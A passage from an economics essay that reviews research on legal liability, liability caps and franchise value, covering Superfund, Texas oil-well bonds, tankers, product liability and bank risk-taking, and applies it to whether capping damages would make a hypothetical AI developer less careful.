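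General Motors, for example, spent years installing an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in one of the cars discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. The recalls began in February 2014, and GM's compensation fund eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths. Without the family's lawsuit, customers might have kept thinking these were ordinary crashes.

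If a cap discourages such lawsuits, it reduces both the damages and the reputational penalty. Suppose that without a cap, trials after Merrow's $1,000 billion accident would reveal that managers had ignored warnings, and φ would be 0.5. With a $20 billion cap, there are fewer trials, less becomes public, and φ is only 0.3. The owners then lose $164 billion under the cap, instead of the $260 billion they would lose under it if φ stayed at 0.5. The cap therefore removes 67 percent of their uncapped loss, rather than 48 percent.

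The size of this effect is uncertain. A $20 billion fund would still attract many lawyers, and a large disaster usually leads to an official inquiry whether or not anyone sues. A presidential commission published its findings on the Deepwater Horizon in January 2011, two years before the main trial began. Lawsuits can also end in confidential settlements that hide the facts. More information doesn't always hurt a company, either. *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes* (2011), a study of explosions in chemical plants, found that vague information increased shareholders' losses, while each additional news article reduced them. If investors fear the worst when they know little, a trial that clears the company could raise its value.

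The wording of a cap probably matters as much as its size. Once claims are certain to exceed a fixed limit, victims win no more money by proving that managers behaved badly, so their lawyers have little reason to look for evidence. The nuclear cap weakens that incentive further, because reactor owners often waive the requirement that victims prove fault in return for the cap. The oil cap had the opposite effect because it did not apply if there was gross negligence or a broken safety rule. Lawyers for the Gulf's fishermen and hotel owners could therefore win billions of dollars by finding out what BP's managers had known.

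## Whether companies with much to lose still respond to legal liability

If companies were careful almost entirely because they feared losing future profits, changing the law on damages would hardly affect their behavior. Economists have tested this by comparing companies subject to a new rule with similar companies that were not. Most of this research concerns pollution. Share prices suggest that customers rarely desert a polluter, so φ is probably close to zero in these cases, and legal costs make up most of what the owners could lose. Liability should therefore matter more in pollution cases than after a disaster that drives customers away.

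### A ruling that protected parent companies

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a contaminated site must pay to clean it up. Cleaning up a major site costs $43 million on average, and a subsidiary that ran a polluting plant may not have the money. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when its parent company had to pay. In some regions a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it. In others it was liable only if it had abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, the usual ground for piercing the corporate veil.

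In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court settled when a parent company is liable for a subsidiary's pollution, largely in favour of parents. Since then, a parent has had to pay only if a court pierces the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting plant. For parents in the stricter regions, the ruling worked rather like a liability cap, because it usually limited their loss to the value of the subsidiary.

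Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment, comparing plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with about half of the plants in each group. They mainly compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, so events that affected a whole company or class of chemicals should not distort the result.

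In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground, relative to other plants. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling could not affect, showed no such increase. The protected companies' plants hardly changed their output or employment, but they made 15 to 17 percent fewer process improvements to reduce waste, so the extra pollution probably came from less effort to prevent it.

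An effect of 5 to 9 percent may be more meaningful than it seems, because the ruling saved a parent money only if a subsidiary ran up a clean-up bill it couldn't pay. Akey and Appel found that the increase came from plants with below-median credit scores, which were more likely to be unable to pay.

The increase was larger, at about 17 percent, for plants whose parents were listed on the stock market. This counts against the claim that franchise value makes liability unimportant, since listed companies often have valuable franchises. But most of the increase came from listed parents that already had clean-ups under way, and among those without clean-ups it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The increase was also about three times as large among parents closer to financial distress. Pollution rose mainly at companies whose executives gained most from a volatile share price.

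The healthier parents may have changed little because they had a valuable business to protect. Their subsidiaries may instead have been able to pay for their own clean-ups, in which case the ruling gave the parents almost nothing. The study can't separate these explanations, and Akey and Appel warn that the plants in these subgroups also differed in other ways.

Investors seem to have valued the protection. In the week or two after the Supreme Court heard the case, shares in the parent companies with the most plants in affected regions gained about 1 percent relative to the others. But they gained nothing extra when the Court announced its decision. Akey and Appel suggest the justices' questions had already revealed how they would rule.

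The study's main weakness here is that it counts routine waste disposal as well as leaks and spills. A company can observe and adjust its waste far more easily than the risk of a rare disaster. Plants also report their own releases, and nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution.

### Making small oil producers pay

A 2001 Texas law provides the opposite test, because it made companies pay for more of the harm they caused. An oil or gas well has to be sealed when it stops producing, or it may leak into groundwater. Sealing one typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The smallest fifth of Texas operators each had annual revenue below about $27,000. An operator of that size could go out of business and leave the state with an unsealed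 "orphan" well.

The law required every operator to post a bond, which is a promise by a third party, such as an insurer, to pay if the operator doesn't. Insurers charged risky operators more. The requirement took effect for each operator when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Operators could not choose that date, so *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) could compare those that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

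The following figures, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, give the percentage of operators that left the industry in each year from March to February.

| Operators | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Many small operators gave up their licences instead of buying a bond. Among the smallest 80% of operators, those that left had also abandoned fewer wells once the law took full effect, with the rate falling from about 0.09 orphan wells per lease to 0.03. The largest operators had abandoned very few wells to begin with, and the change in their rate was not statistically significant.

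Other measures of safety also improved. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent. The number of blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. To check whether a national trend had caused the improvement, Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison and still found a 51 percent fall in blowouts.

The blowout figures cover the whole state because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to operators. Some of the improvement came from careless operators leaving, with most of their production passing to larger companies with better records. Because insurers could charge careless operators more, the study measures the combined effect of liability and insurance.

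The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large drillers' violations did not change noticeably. This does not show that companies with much to lose would be careful without liability, because these drillers could already pay for most of the damage they might do, so the law barely changed their exposure. Their good record before 2001 could have come from a wish to stay in business, the threat of lawsuits, or both. Finding out which would have required removing the threat of lawsuits.

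### Leaving dangerous work to smaller companies

A company with much to lose can respond to greater liability by becoming more careful or by leaving the dangerous work to a company with less to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of the second response in American industry between 1967 and 1980, when companies became much more likely to have to pay workers who fell ill from handling dangerous substances. Such illnesses can take decades to appear, so a small company could make money for years and close before the claims arrived.

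Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries by how often their workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. After liability increased, small companies entered the more hazardous industries at significantly higher rates. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies had handed their most dangerous tasks to small, specialized ones.

The weakness of this study is that small companies might have multiplied for another reason. van ’t Veld and colleagues point out that a company too poor to pay full damages has lower expected costs, so it can undercut a richer rival even if the rival outsources nothing. In *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb used the same data to look for outsourcing directly, and found that companies facing this kind of liability were more likely to outsource some stages of production.

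In the model by van 't Veld and colleagues, greater liability favours large companies rather than small ones if the large ones are good enough at preventing accidents. A company twice the size, spending the same amount on safety per unit of output, must have at most half as many accidents per unit. It then has no more accidents in total than the smaller company, and it can spread the cost of each over twice the output.

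Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tested whether more liability led to fewer accidents by comparing American states, some of which made polluters pay regardless of fault under their own versions of the Superfund law. They found that these states had fewer and less severe toxic releases as a result, but only after accounting for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted the rule. Small companies may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number did not necessarily grow.

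More recently, some large companies have worked to shed their liabilities. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Environmental Spinoffs* (2020) describes companies that moved their environmental debts into new firms without enough money to pay them. The oil company Kerr-McGee, for example, left decades of such debts with its chemicals business, Tronox, which it spun off in 2006. Tronox went bankrupt three years later. In 2014 Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, agreed to pay $5.15 billion to settle claims that the spin-off had defrauded Tronox's creditors.

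Something similar may happen with individual oil wells. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found that American wells that bring in little revenue often pass to companies with lower revenue. Wells that change hands later produce about as much as others but are less likely to be sealed.

Managers would have little reason to spend money restructuring a business to avoid liability if they thought a serious accident would ruin the company whatever the courts decided. So this evidence counts against the claim that legal liability is a minor concern for companies with valuable businesses. But it doesn't show that liability makes them more careful. If restructuring moves the work to a company that can't pay for the harm it causes, the public may be less safe than before.

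### Oil tankers after 1990

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is the closest thing to an experiment in removing a liability cap. It effectively removed the dollar limits on damages for tankers, although it capped damages for offshore rigs like the one BP was using in 2010. If the fear of losing their business had already deterred tanker owners as much as liability could, removing the limits would not have changed their behavior.

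Instead, some of the largest companies pulled back. The oil companies Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. The Danish company A.P. Moeller, one of the biggest independent tanker owners, soon did the same. Refiners, which used to take legal ownership of oil at the foreign port, began waiting until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage for at least 10 cents a barrel, or $100,000 for a cargo of a million barrels.

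These reactions are revealing because Shell was one of the most valuable companies in the world. A big spill could have damaged its reputation both before and after the Act, but the Act greatly increased the damages it might owe. The evidence is limited because it comes from newspaper reports of company announcements, which may have been meant to persuade Congress to soften the law. The companies may also have been reacting to the wreck of the *Exxon Valdez* in 1989, which had just reminded them how much a spill could cost.

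It is also unclear from the announcements whether the oil travelled more safely. The danger could have increased if companies with a single old tanker replaced Shell's well-run ships. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that in 1991 large shippers were moving oil to small "ferry" ships instead of bringing their own tankers into American waters. Each transfer at sea is another chance for a spill.

Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised liability for spills, but this is poor evidence that higher liability made them safer. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls and gradually banned single-hulled ones. Large spills had already been declining around the world since the 1970s. Comparing American waters with other countries' doesn't isolate the effect of liability either, because international rules soon required double hulls too.

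### When liability adds little

Research on the safety of consumer products gives the other side better support. Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, reviewed it in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), which challenged the prevailing view among judges and legal scholars. They argue that widely sold products would usually be about as safe if injured customers couldn't sue, because customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous and regulators set safety standards for cars, medicines and aircraft. Liability improves safety only if it leads to precautions that neither customers nor regulators have already brought about.

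Light aircraft are one of their examples. Manufacturers' spending on lawsuits rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accidents had been becoming rarer for decades, but the decline then slowed, when it should have sped up if liability had made the aircraft much safer. One study found that liability had increased accidents, because it made new planes so expensive that people kept flying old ones.

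Studies of cars came to similar conclusions. John Graham examined deaths on American roads from 1950 to 1988 and detected no benefit from product liability. He also studied five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which could explode in a crash, and found that manufacturers had acted mainly because of concern for their reputations and pressure from regulators. An earlier study by George Priest found no effect on general accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s, though his data included many accidents unrelated to faulty products.

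If car makers redesign a dangerous fuel tank mainly to preserve future sales, their franchise value is protecting the public, which fits the argument that liability caps are nearly irrelevant. And if a large increase in liability adds little deterrence, a cap might not reduce deterrence much.

The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky (2010) replied that Polinsky and Shavell had not shown that liability fails to make products safer. They also objected to judging product liability by its costs and benefits alone, since it lets injured people hold a company to account for wronging them. Polinsky and Shavell defended their skepticism in a rejoinder.

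The first objection is the relevant one here, and it has some force. The aircraft and car studies mostly track accident rates over time, with no comparison group that faced the same changes in technology and regulation but no increase in liability. A modest benefit could easily go undetected. The studies also cover a period when liability grew from an already substantial level, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if it almost disappeared. Polinsky and Shavell themselves note that lawsuits can alert customers and regulators to a danger. Some of the apparent effect of reputation may therefore depend on liability.

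More importantly, the argument was never meant to cover harm to people who aren't customers. Someone buying a light aircraft has an excellent reason to ask about its safety record. Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are not customers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill or homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. Trout similarly argues that market forces reinforce liability for accidents with a company's products but do too little to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders.

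An AI developer can harm both its customers and other people. If its model gives a hospital bad advice, the hospital can switch to a competitor. If somebody uses the model to attack a power grid, most of the people who lose electricity will have no contract with the developer to cancel. A cap on liability for catastrophes would mostly concern harm to people who aren't customers, and the reassuring research on cars and aircraft applies least to that kind of harm. That research also covers industries with strict regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has to approve every aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it.

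### The companies most like a valuable AI developer

Few of the companies in these studies resemble one that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars. Most Texas oil producers were tiny, and even the largest fifth included companies with revenue of about $1 million a year. The small companies that entered hazardous industries in the 1970s had little to lose, which was their main attraction. Both studies show how companies behave when they can avoid paying for most of the damage they do. A low cap would put a valuable AI developer in a similar legal position, but the developer would still have far more future profit to lose than the small companies did.

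The publicly traded parent companies in the Bestfoods study are a closer match to a thriving AI developer. On average they responded more strongly than other parents, so it is hard to argue that having a stock market value is enough to make liability irrelevant. But the financially healthier ones, which most resemble such a developer, responded less. Shell is an even closer match, but there is no measure of how its withdrawal affected safety.

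The chemical company DuPont polluted drinking water near its West Virginia factory for decades with a chemical used to make Teflon. The pollution eventually cost the company around a billion dollars. Roy Shapira and the economist Luigi Zingales studied internal documents that came out in the trials. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), they conclude that polluting was the profitable choice, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught, even though preventing it would have cost less than the harm to people's health. They also conclude that DuPont's managers were neither ignorant nor poorly supervised.

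DuPont had plenty of assets and, as one of America's most respected companies, a good reputation to lose. Reputation, regulation and uncapped liability still failed to stop it from polluting. Shapira and Zingales attribute this partly to DuPont's control over what outsiders knew. A liability cap would have reduced a deterrent that was already too weak. However, DuPont is a single case that researchers chose because things went wrong, and companies that decided not to pollute leave no trial records to study.

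Together these studies give good reason to believe that solvent companies pay attention to legal liability when they harm people who aren't their customers. But they can't show how much less careful a company would be under a low cap when an accident could destroy its business, which is the case that matters most to an AI developer. The ordinary pollution they measure doesn't threaten a company's survival, and none of the laws they examine capped damages for catastrophes at a small fraction of a healthy company's value. In the Merrow model, a low cap removed most of the owners' potential loss if customers stayed after an accident, but very little if the accident destroyed nearly all of the franchise. The evidence on pollution and small oil producers mostly concerns companies whose customers would stay, so it provides almost no test of how companies behave when they could lose the franchise.

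## What banks show about franchise value and caution

Banks offer the longest-running test of whether the fear of losing future profits makes a company careful. When a bank fails, its owners usually lose the whole business, including its future profits. Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether banks with more future profits to lose take fewer risks.

### How deposit insurance resembles a cap

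Deposit insurance is a government promise to repay depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. Without it, depositors would demand higher interest from a reckless bank or move their money elsewhere, but insured depositors have little reason to do either. When a bank's loans go bad, its owners lose their stake and the insurer covers the remaining shortfall. If the insurer charges safe and risky banks the same premium, owners can keep the profit from a risky loan and leave much of the possible loss to the insurer. Economists call this moral hazard. A liability cap similarly leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the losses above the cap.

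But the insurer repays a failed bank's depositors, whereas the victims of an AI disaster might get nothing beyond the cap. Regulators can also close a failed bank, while a company that has paid capped damages keeps its business. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking* (Suarez, 1994) explains that regulators do this by either cancelling the bank's charter, which is its licence to operate, or transferring the charter to new owners.

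In the Merrow model, a bank's owners face a φ of 1, because they lose the entire franchise if the bank fails. Banking research can therefore test whether owners are careful when they would certainly lose a valuable franchise, but not how they would behave if a cap let them keep it. Supervisors also inspect banks and make them hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do, so some of the caution that researchers observe may be due to supervision.

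### When gambling pays

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models when a bank will behave prudently. Each period, the bank chooses between a safe investment and a gamble that pays more if it succeeds but less on average. If the gamble fails, the bank can't repay its depositors and a regulator closes it.

Write g for the extra profit the owners expect from gambling for one period, and q for the added chance of failure. The bank's franchise value is F, and δ is what a dollar received next period is worth today. The owners choose the safe investment if

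g < qδF.

Owners do better by not gambling when the one-period gain from gambling is smaller than the added chance of failure times the discounted franchise value. Suppose gambling brings in 5 and adds a 10 percent chance of failure. Gambling is then worthwhile if the discounted franchise value is 40, because the owners expect to lose 4 of it, but not if it is 60, because they expect to lose 6.

Whether a bank gambles depends on its owners' patience as much as on its profits. If a bank earns 3 a year and its owners value next year's dollar at 95 cents, its future profits are worth 57 and it turns down the gamble. At 90 cents, those profits are worth only 27 and the bank takes the gamble.

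The condition does not include the insurer's loss, so a gamble that could cost the insurer 20 and one that could cost it 2,000 are equally attractive to the owners if g and q are the same. A valuable franchise can therefore prevent a very harmful gamble, but only if the gamble offers too little profit to justify risking the franchise.

The condition also applies to Merrow if we replace the franchise value with the owners' loss in an accident. Suppose Merrow could gain $10 billion by skipping several months of safety tests, and that this would add five percentage points to the chance of a $1,000 billion accident. Expected harm rises by $50 billion, so skipping the tests would be bad for society. Whether the owners would gain from skipping them depends on the cap and on φ.

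| | Owners' loss in an accident ($ billion) | Expected loss from skipping tests ($ billion) | Does skipping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 500 | 25 | No |
| Cap of 20, φ = 0 | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Cap of 20, φ = 0.36 | 193 | 9.6 | Yes |
| Cap of 20, φ = 0.5 | 260 | 13 | No |
| Cap of 20, φ = 0.95 | 476 | 24 | No |

When Merrow could adjust its safety spending dollar by dollar, a cap of 20 always reduced care at least a little. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, the cap changes the decision only if φ is below 0.375. The highest estimate for BP after the Deepwater Horizon spill was 0.36, just below that threshold. The threshold would be higher if the shortcut were more tempting.

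Hellmann and his co-authors also found that requiring banks to hold more capital can encourage the gambling it is meant to prevent. The requirement makes a bank's owners lose more when a gamble fails. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers the bank's profits in every future year, which makes the franchise less valuable. If the owners are patient enough, the second effect is larger. They preferred to combine capital rules with a ceiling on the interest that banks may pay depositors, which protects future profits. Compulsory insurance for AI developers could have a similar side effect if premiums were high and did not fall when a developer took more care.

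### All or nothing

A bank can usually choose how large a gamble to take. In 1984 the economist Alan Marcus showed that owners weigh the value of deposit insurance, which rises with risk, against the charter value they would lose in a failure. Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, give a simple version. They assume that safe and risky investments earn the same on average. If p is the chance of failure and S is the average shortfall the insurer would then have to cover, risk-taking gains the owners

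p(S − F).

Suppose the franchise value F is 50. A moderately risky plan has a 10 percent chance of failure with a shortfall of 20, so it costs the owners 3 on average. An extreme plan has a 40 percent chance of failure with a shortfall of 80, and it gains them 12 on average. Taking no risk gains them nothing, so they prefer the extreme plan. If regulators make that plan impossible, the owners take no risk, because the moderate plan would lose them money.

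In Suarez's model, a small fall in a bank's market power or a small loosening of the rules can move the bank from the safest choice to the riskiest, a pattern economists call "bang-bang" behaviour. A slow decline in franchise value might therefore do no visible harm for years and then cause a wave of failures.

Park and Peristiani estimated the tipping point for American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 1986 and 1992. They used records of failures to calculate each company's chance of failing within a year, and compared it with the company's market value. Higher risk went with lower market value until the chance of failure reached about 17 percent a year, after which the relationship reversed. Only about 3 percent of the companies were past that point, even though this was a bad time for banks. Shareholders in the rest had more to lose than to gain from risk.

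This supports the idea that a valuable business makes owners cautious, though bad loans explain part of the pattern. Banks with bad loans are both more likely to fail and worth less, however cautious their owners are. Park and Peristiani adjusted for overdue loans to reduce this problem.

### Gambling for resurrection

Owners are most tempted to gamble when they have already lost nearly everything, a behavior known as gambling for resurrection. Suppose a bank has assets of 90 and insured deposits of 100. If it plays safe, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 10. If it makes a bet with a 20 percent chance of winning 30 and an 80 percent chance of losing 20, a win leaves the owners with 20 and a loss still leaves them with nothing. The bet loses 10 on average, but the owners' expected payoff rises from 0 to 4, while the insurer's expected payout rises from 10 to 24.

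Many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, did this in the 1980s. Thrifts funded long-term, fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, they had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages earned the same. Congress and the White House let hundreds of insolvent thrifts stay open with insured deposits, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Many thrifts used those deposits to buy high-risk corporate bonds and commercial property, according to Demsetz and colleagues. Investors apparently approved, as a 1994 study by Brewer and Mondschean, cited by Park and Peristiani, found that risky bonds were associated with higher share returns at thrifts with little capital. Hellmann and his co-authors put the losses from the crisis at $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of GDP.

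A version of this problem supports liability caps. Suppose Merrow has already caused one accident and faces a $1 trillion claim that will take years to settle. Without a cap, its owners expect to lose the company, so they have little reason to prevent a second accident and good reason to take desperate risks. With a $20 billion cap and loyal customers, they still have $480 billion to protect. But this argument applies only after the first accident, and a cap reduces care before it. Bankruptcy also offers some protection that the insolvent thrifts lacked, because a judge and creditors would monitor Merrow's managers. However, those managers would normally stay in charge at first, and a developer could do a lot of damage before anyone filed for bankruptcy.

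### Keeley's explanation of the 1980s

American deposit insurance began in the 1930s and charged every bank the same rate, which should have encouraged banks to take excessive risks from the start. Yet bank failures became a serious problem only in the 1980s, when they averaged almost 100 a year, the highest rate in half a century. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that banks had earlier been too profitable to take such risks, because laws kept competitors out of their local markets. As states relaxed those laws and other financial companies began to offer similar services, charter values fell and banks had less to lose.

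In a 1988 working paper of the same title, Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value by Tobin's q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value. As with Tarn Chemicals, the market value of the assets is estimated by adding the market value of the shares to the recorded debts. A bank with shares worth $40 million, debts of $480 million and recorded assets of $500 million has a q of 1.04. Its charter value is $20 million, or 4 percent of its recorded assets.

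*Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) reports that the average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. It also reports that charter values tended to fall when states let banks open more in-state branches, as they should if Keeley's explanation is right.

Keeley measured a bank's risk by the interest rate it paid on large certificates of deposit and by its ratio of capital to assets, with both at market value. The certificates often exceeded the insurance limit, so buyers had reason to demand higher rates from risky banks. Banks with lower charter values had less capital and a higher risk of default. The capital ratio is the weaker evidence because it and q both depend on share prices. If investors become more optimistic about a bank, both ratios rise even if its managers have changed nothing.

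### Banks with something to lose

Demsetz and colleagues studied more than 100 bank holding companies over a later period, from 1986 to 1994. They measured risk mainly by how much a company's share price moved from week to week. Companies with a franchise value of 5 percent of their assets were about 18 percent less risky than similar companies with none.

They also found that the more valuable companies had reduced their risk by holding more capital and spreading their lending more evenly across different kinds of borrowers. These companies did not make fewer business loans, which are riskier than mortgages. The authors suggest that changing whom it lends to may be costly for a bank, so it reduces risk in ways that leave its main business alone. An AI developer might likewise spend more on safety tests or security without giving up its most dangerous product.

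Managers' interests could also have affected these results. Managers who own few shares but depend on their jobs may avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) considered this explanation together with franchise value. The three economists had already reported that franchise value still mattered after they allowed for how much of the company managers owned.

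These banks had far less future profit at stake than an AI developer does. Their franchise value averaged about 2 percent of assets and their capital about 6 percent, so franchise value was roughly a quarter of what shareholders could lose, compared with 96 percent for Merrow. If a modest franchise makes banks noticeably safer, a huge one might have a much larger effect, though Demsetz and colleagues expected the effect to shrink as franchise value grew, because a bank that is already unlikely to fail gains little from further caution.

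### The Texas property crash

Comparing valuable banks with less valuable ones can't show whether a bank's value makes it cautious, because good management may make a bank both profitable and careful. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, used the collapse of Texas property prices in the 1980s as a better test.

Oil prices fell steeply in 1986, and a new federal tax law made property a less attractive investment. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level. Texas thrifts, which mostly made home loans, lost their current profits through no fault of their own. Some could still expect good profits later because they had few local competitors, while others could expect little profit. State law gave all of them unusual freedom to choose their investments.

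The two groups diverged in risk, as the theory of all-or-nothing choices predicts. Thrifts with low franchise value were more likely to increase their risk, and the gap in risk between the safest and riskiest thrifts widened. The link between low franchise value and high risk also became stronger than before the crash.

That last comparison makes the study persuasive. If better management had made some thrifts both valuable and safe, it would have done so before the crash too. Gan measured how much the link between franchise value and caution changed, which removed any such bias that stayed about the same size. Gan also estimated franchise value partly from how concentrated each thrift's local market was, which its managers couldn't easily change.

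Texas thrifts provide the best evidence here that expecting future profits can make a company careful. They also show that the effect disappears quickly when the prospects are poor. An AI developer that had fallen behind its competitors would have less to lose, and its investors might welcome a desperate gamble.

### Later studies that disagree

Studies of banks have not consistently found a link between franchise value and caution. Gan lists two from the 1990s in which the link depended on the years covered, and a third in which banks with plenty of capital did not behave as the theory predicts.

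Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, followed American bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003. More than half of the companies were worth less on the stock market than in their own accounts in mid-1990, but almost all were worth more by the end of 2003. The influence of franchise value on risk-taking was strong when franchise values were low and weakened after they had risen. This is the opposite of what we would expect if franchise value makes banks careful, because its influence should then have been easiest to see in the later years.

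Furlong and Kwan offer an explanation that preserves part of the theory. By the later years, banks held much more capital, and their uninsured lenders had begun to charge more for risk. Both pressures restrained banks, so franchise value made less difference. On this view, how much the fear of losing a franchise matters depends on what else restrains the company.

*Nonlinearity of Bank Capital and Charter Values* (Jokipii, 2009) examines how much capital more than 600 banking companies held above the legal minimum from 1986 to 2008. Among banks with below-average charter values, those with more valuable charters held more spare capital. Above roughly the median, the amount stayed about the same however valuable the charter was. Jokipii suggests that the most valuable banks expected the government to rescue them. They may also have felt safe enough already. Either way, the result is a reason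 not to assume that a developer worth $500 billion will be much more careful than one worth $50 billion.

Economists have also questioned whether competition makes banks reckless. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* (Arping 2019) presents a model in which competition lowers a bank's profit margins and brings it closer to failure, and the bank may respond by making safer loans. More banks still fail, because thinner margins leave them less money to cover bad loans. A company can therefore become more careful and more likely to fail at the same time, which studies that use failures to measure recklessness would miss.

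*Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) presents the most direct challenge, using a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, a period that includes the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Companies with higher franchise value later held less capital and had a higher risk of insolvency, the opposite of what Demsetz and colleagues found.

That crisis is hard to reconcile with the theory. Atkeson, Davernas and colleagues report in *Government Guarantees and the Valuation of American Banks* that the market value of bank shares was close to their book value until the 1990s, and that the ratio of market to book value more than doubled between 1996 and 2007. So by the usual measure, American banks had unusually large franchises to protect just before the worst banking crisis since the 1930s. Their chief executives, who also had large personal fortunes at stake,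 did not prevent it.

In the standard models De Nicolò examined, owners still have an incentive to avoid losing a valuable business, but valuable banks need not turn out safer once other influences are at work. For instance, a bank with secure profits may decide that it can get by with less capital, and owners who value their franchise can still misjudge what endangers it.

### When risk raises market value

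All these studies measure franchise value with share prices, which risk-taking can itself push up. Gan explains that this is a particular problem for banks because their market value includes the value of the government's guarantee, along with book value and franchise value. Shareholders benefit from the guarantee because the insurer covers losses beyond their stake, and it becomes more valuable as the bank takes more risk.

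Suppose a cautious bank and a reckless bank each have a market value 20 above book value. All 20 might be franchise value at the cautious bank, but only 5 at the reckless one, with the other 15 coming from the government guarantee. A researcher using q would conclude that both have 20 to lose. If many banks are like the reckless one, high market values will go with high risk, and franchise value will seem not to deter risk even if it does. De Nicolò found that profits from government guarantees raised measured franchise value, so this measurement problem may explain part of that study's result.

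Atkeson and colleagues argue that guarantees also matter for the rise in bank values before 2008. In a 2006 study, Furlong and Kwan reached a different conclusion about the years up to 2003. They found that size increasingly counted against the very largest banks, which should have gained most from it if investors had been paying for the prospect of a rescue. They attributed the rise more to better efficiency and a strong economy.

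Other errors make franchise value look more effective than it is. Bad loans reduce a bank's market value and also count as evidence of risk, so they link low value to high risk even if franchise value does not make banks more careful. Share prices also tend to swing more after they fall, which affects the risk measure Demsetz and colleagues used. They measured franchise value at the start of each year and risk during that year, so that the risk could not have caused the value. But a bank that took large risks last year will probably take them this year too, and its market value at the start of the year will already reflect them.

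The same problem would arise with an AI developer. Investors may value it at $500 billion because it releases powerful models faster than its competitors, and some of that speed may come from taking less care. Its high value would then partly reflect the risks it takes, so nobody could infer from that value that its managers were cautious.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed that owners can lose a franchise before they have a chance to protect it. The bank was the 16th largest in the United States, according to the FRBSF Economic Letter, and it failed because of rising interest rates rather than bad loans. Regulators protected all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, but not its shareholders.

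Much of a bank's franchise value comes from its deposits, because many customers accept less interest than they could earn elsewhere. When market rates rise, the bonds a bank already owns lose value. But the bank saves more by paying its depositors low rates, so its deposits become more valuable and can make up for the loss. The European Central Bank (2025) notes this benefit and adds that a valuable deposit business may make a bank less willing to take risks.

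The protection works only while depositors stay. *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2023) shows that this dependence alone can cause a run. Suppose a bank owes depositors 92, its bonds have fallen to 88, and its deposit business is worth 10. The bank is worth 6 to its owners if everybody stays, but if everybody leaves, the 10 disappears and the bank has only 88 to pay out. The last uninsured depositors to leave would lose money, so each has a reason to leave first. This can happen even if the bank can sell all its bonds immediately at the market price. Higher interest rates increase the danger because more of the bank's value then depends on depositors staying.

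A bank that relies on its franchise to offset losses may also take risks it would otherwise avoid, such as buying more long-term bonds. That offset may not exist, since researchers writing for the Hoover Institution estimate that higher rates reduced the franchise value of the median American bank by about 2.2 percent of the bank's assets, adding to the losses on its bonds. Economists disagree about whether bank franchises gained or lost value, so a bank's managers are unlikely to know how much they have to protect.

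*Book Value Risk Management of Banks* reports that many banks responded to the losses by reclassifying securities, $1 trillion in total, as investments they would hold to maturity, which kept the fall in market value out of their recorded capital. They did this instead of hedging (buying protection against further losses), and the more vulnerable banks were more likely to do it. One would expect this of owners who had little left to lose and hoped that rates would fall, but managers who underestimated the danger might have done the same.

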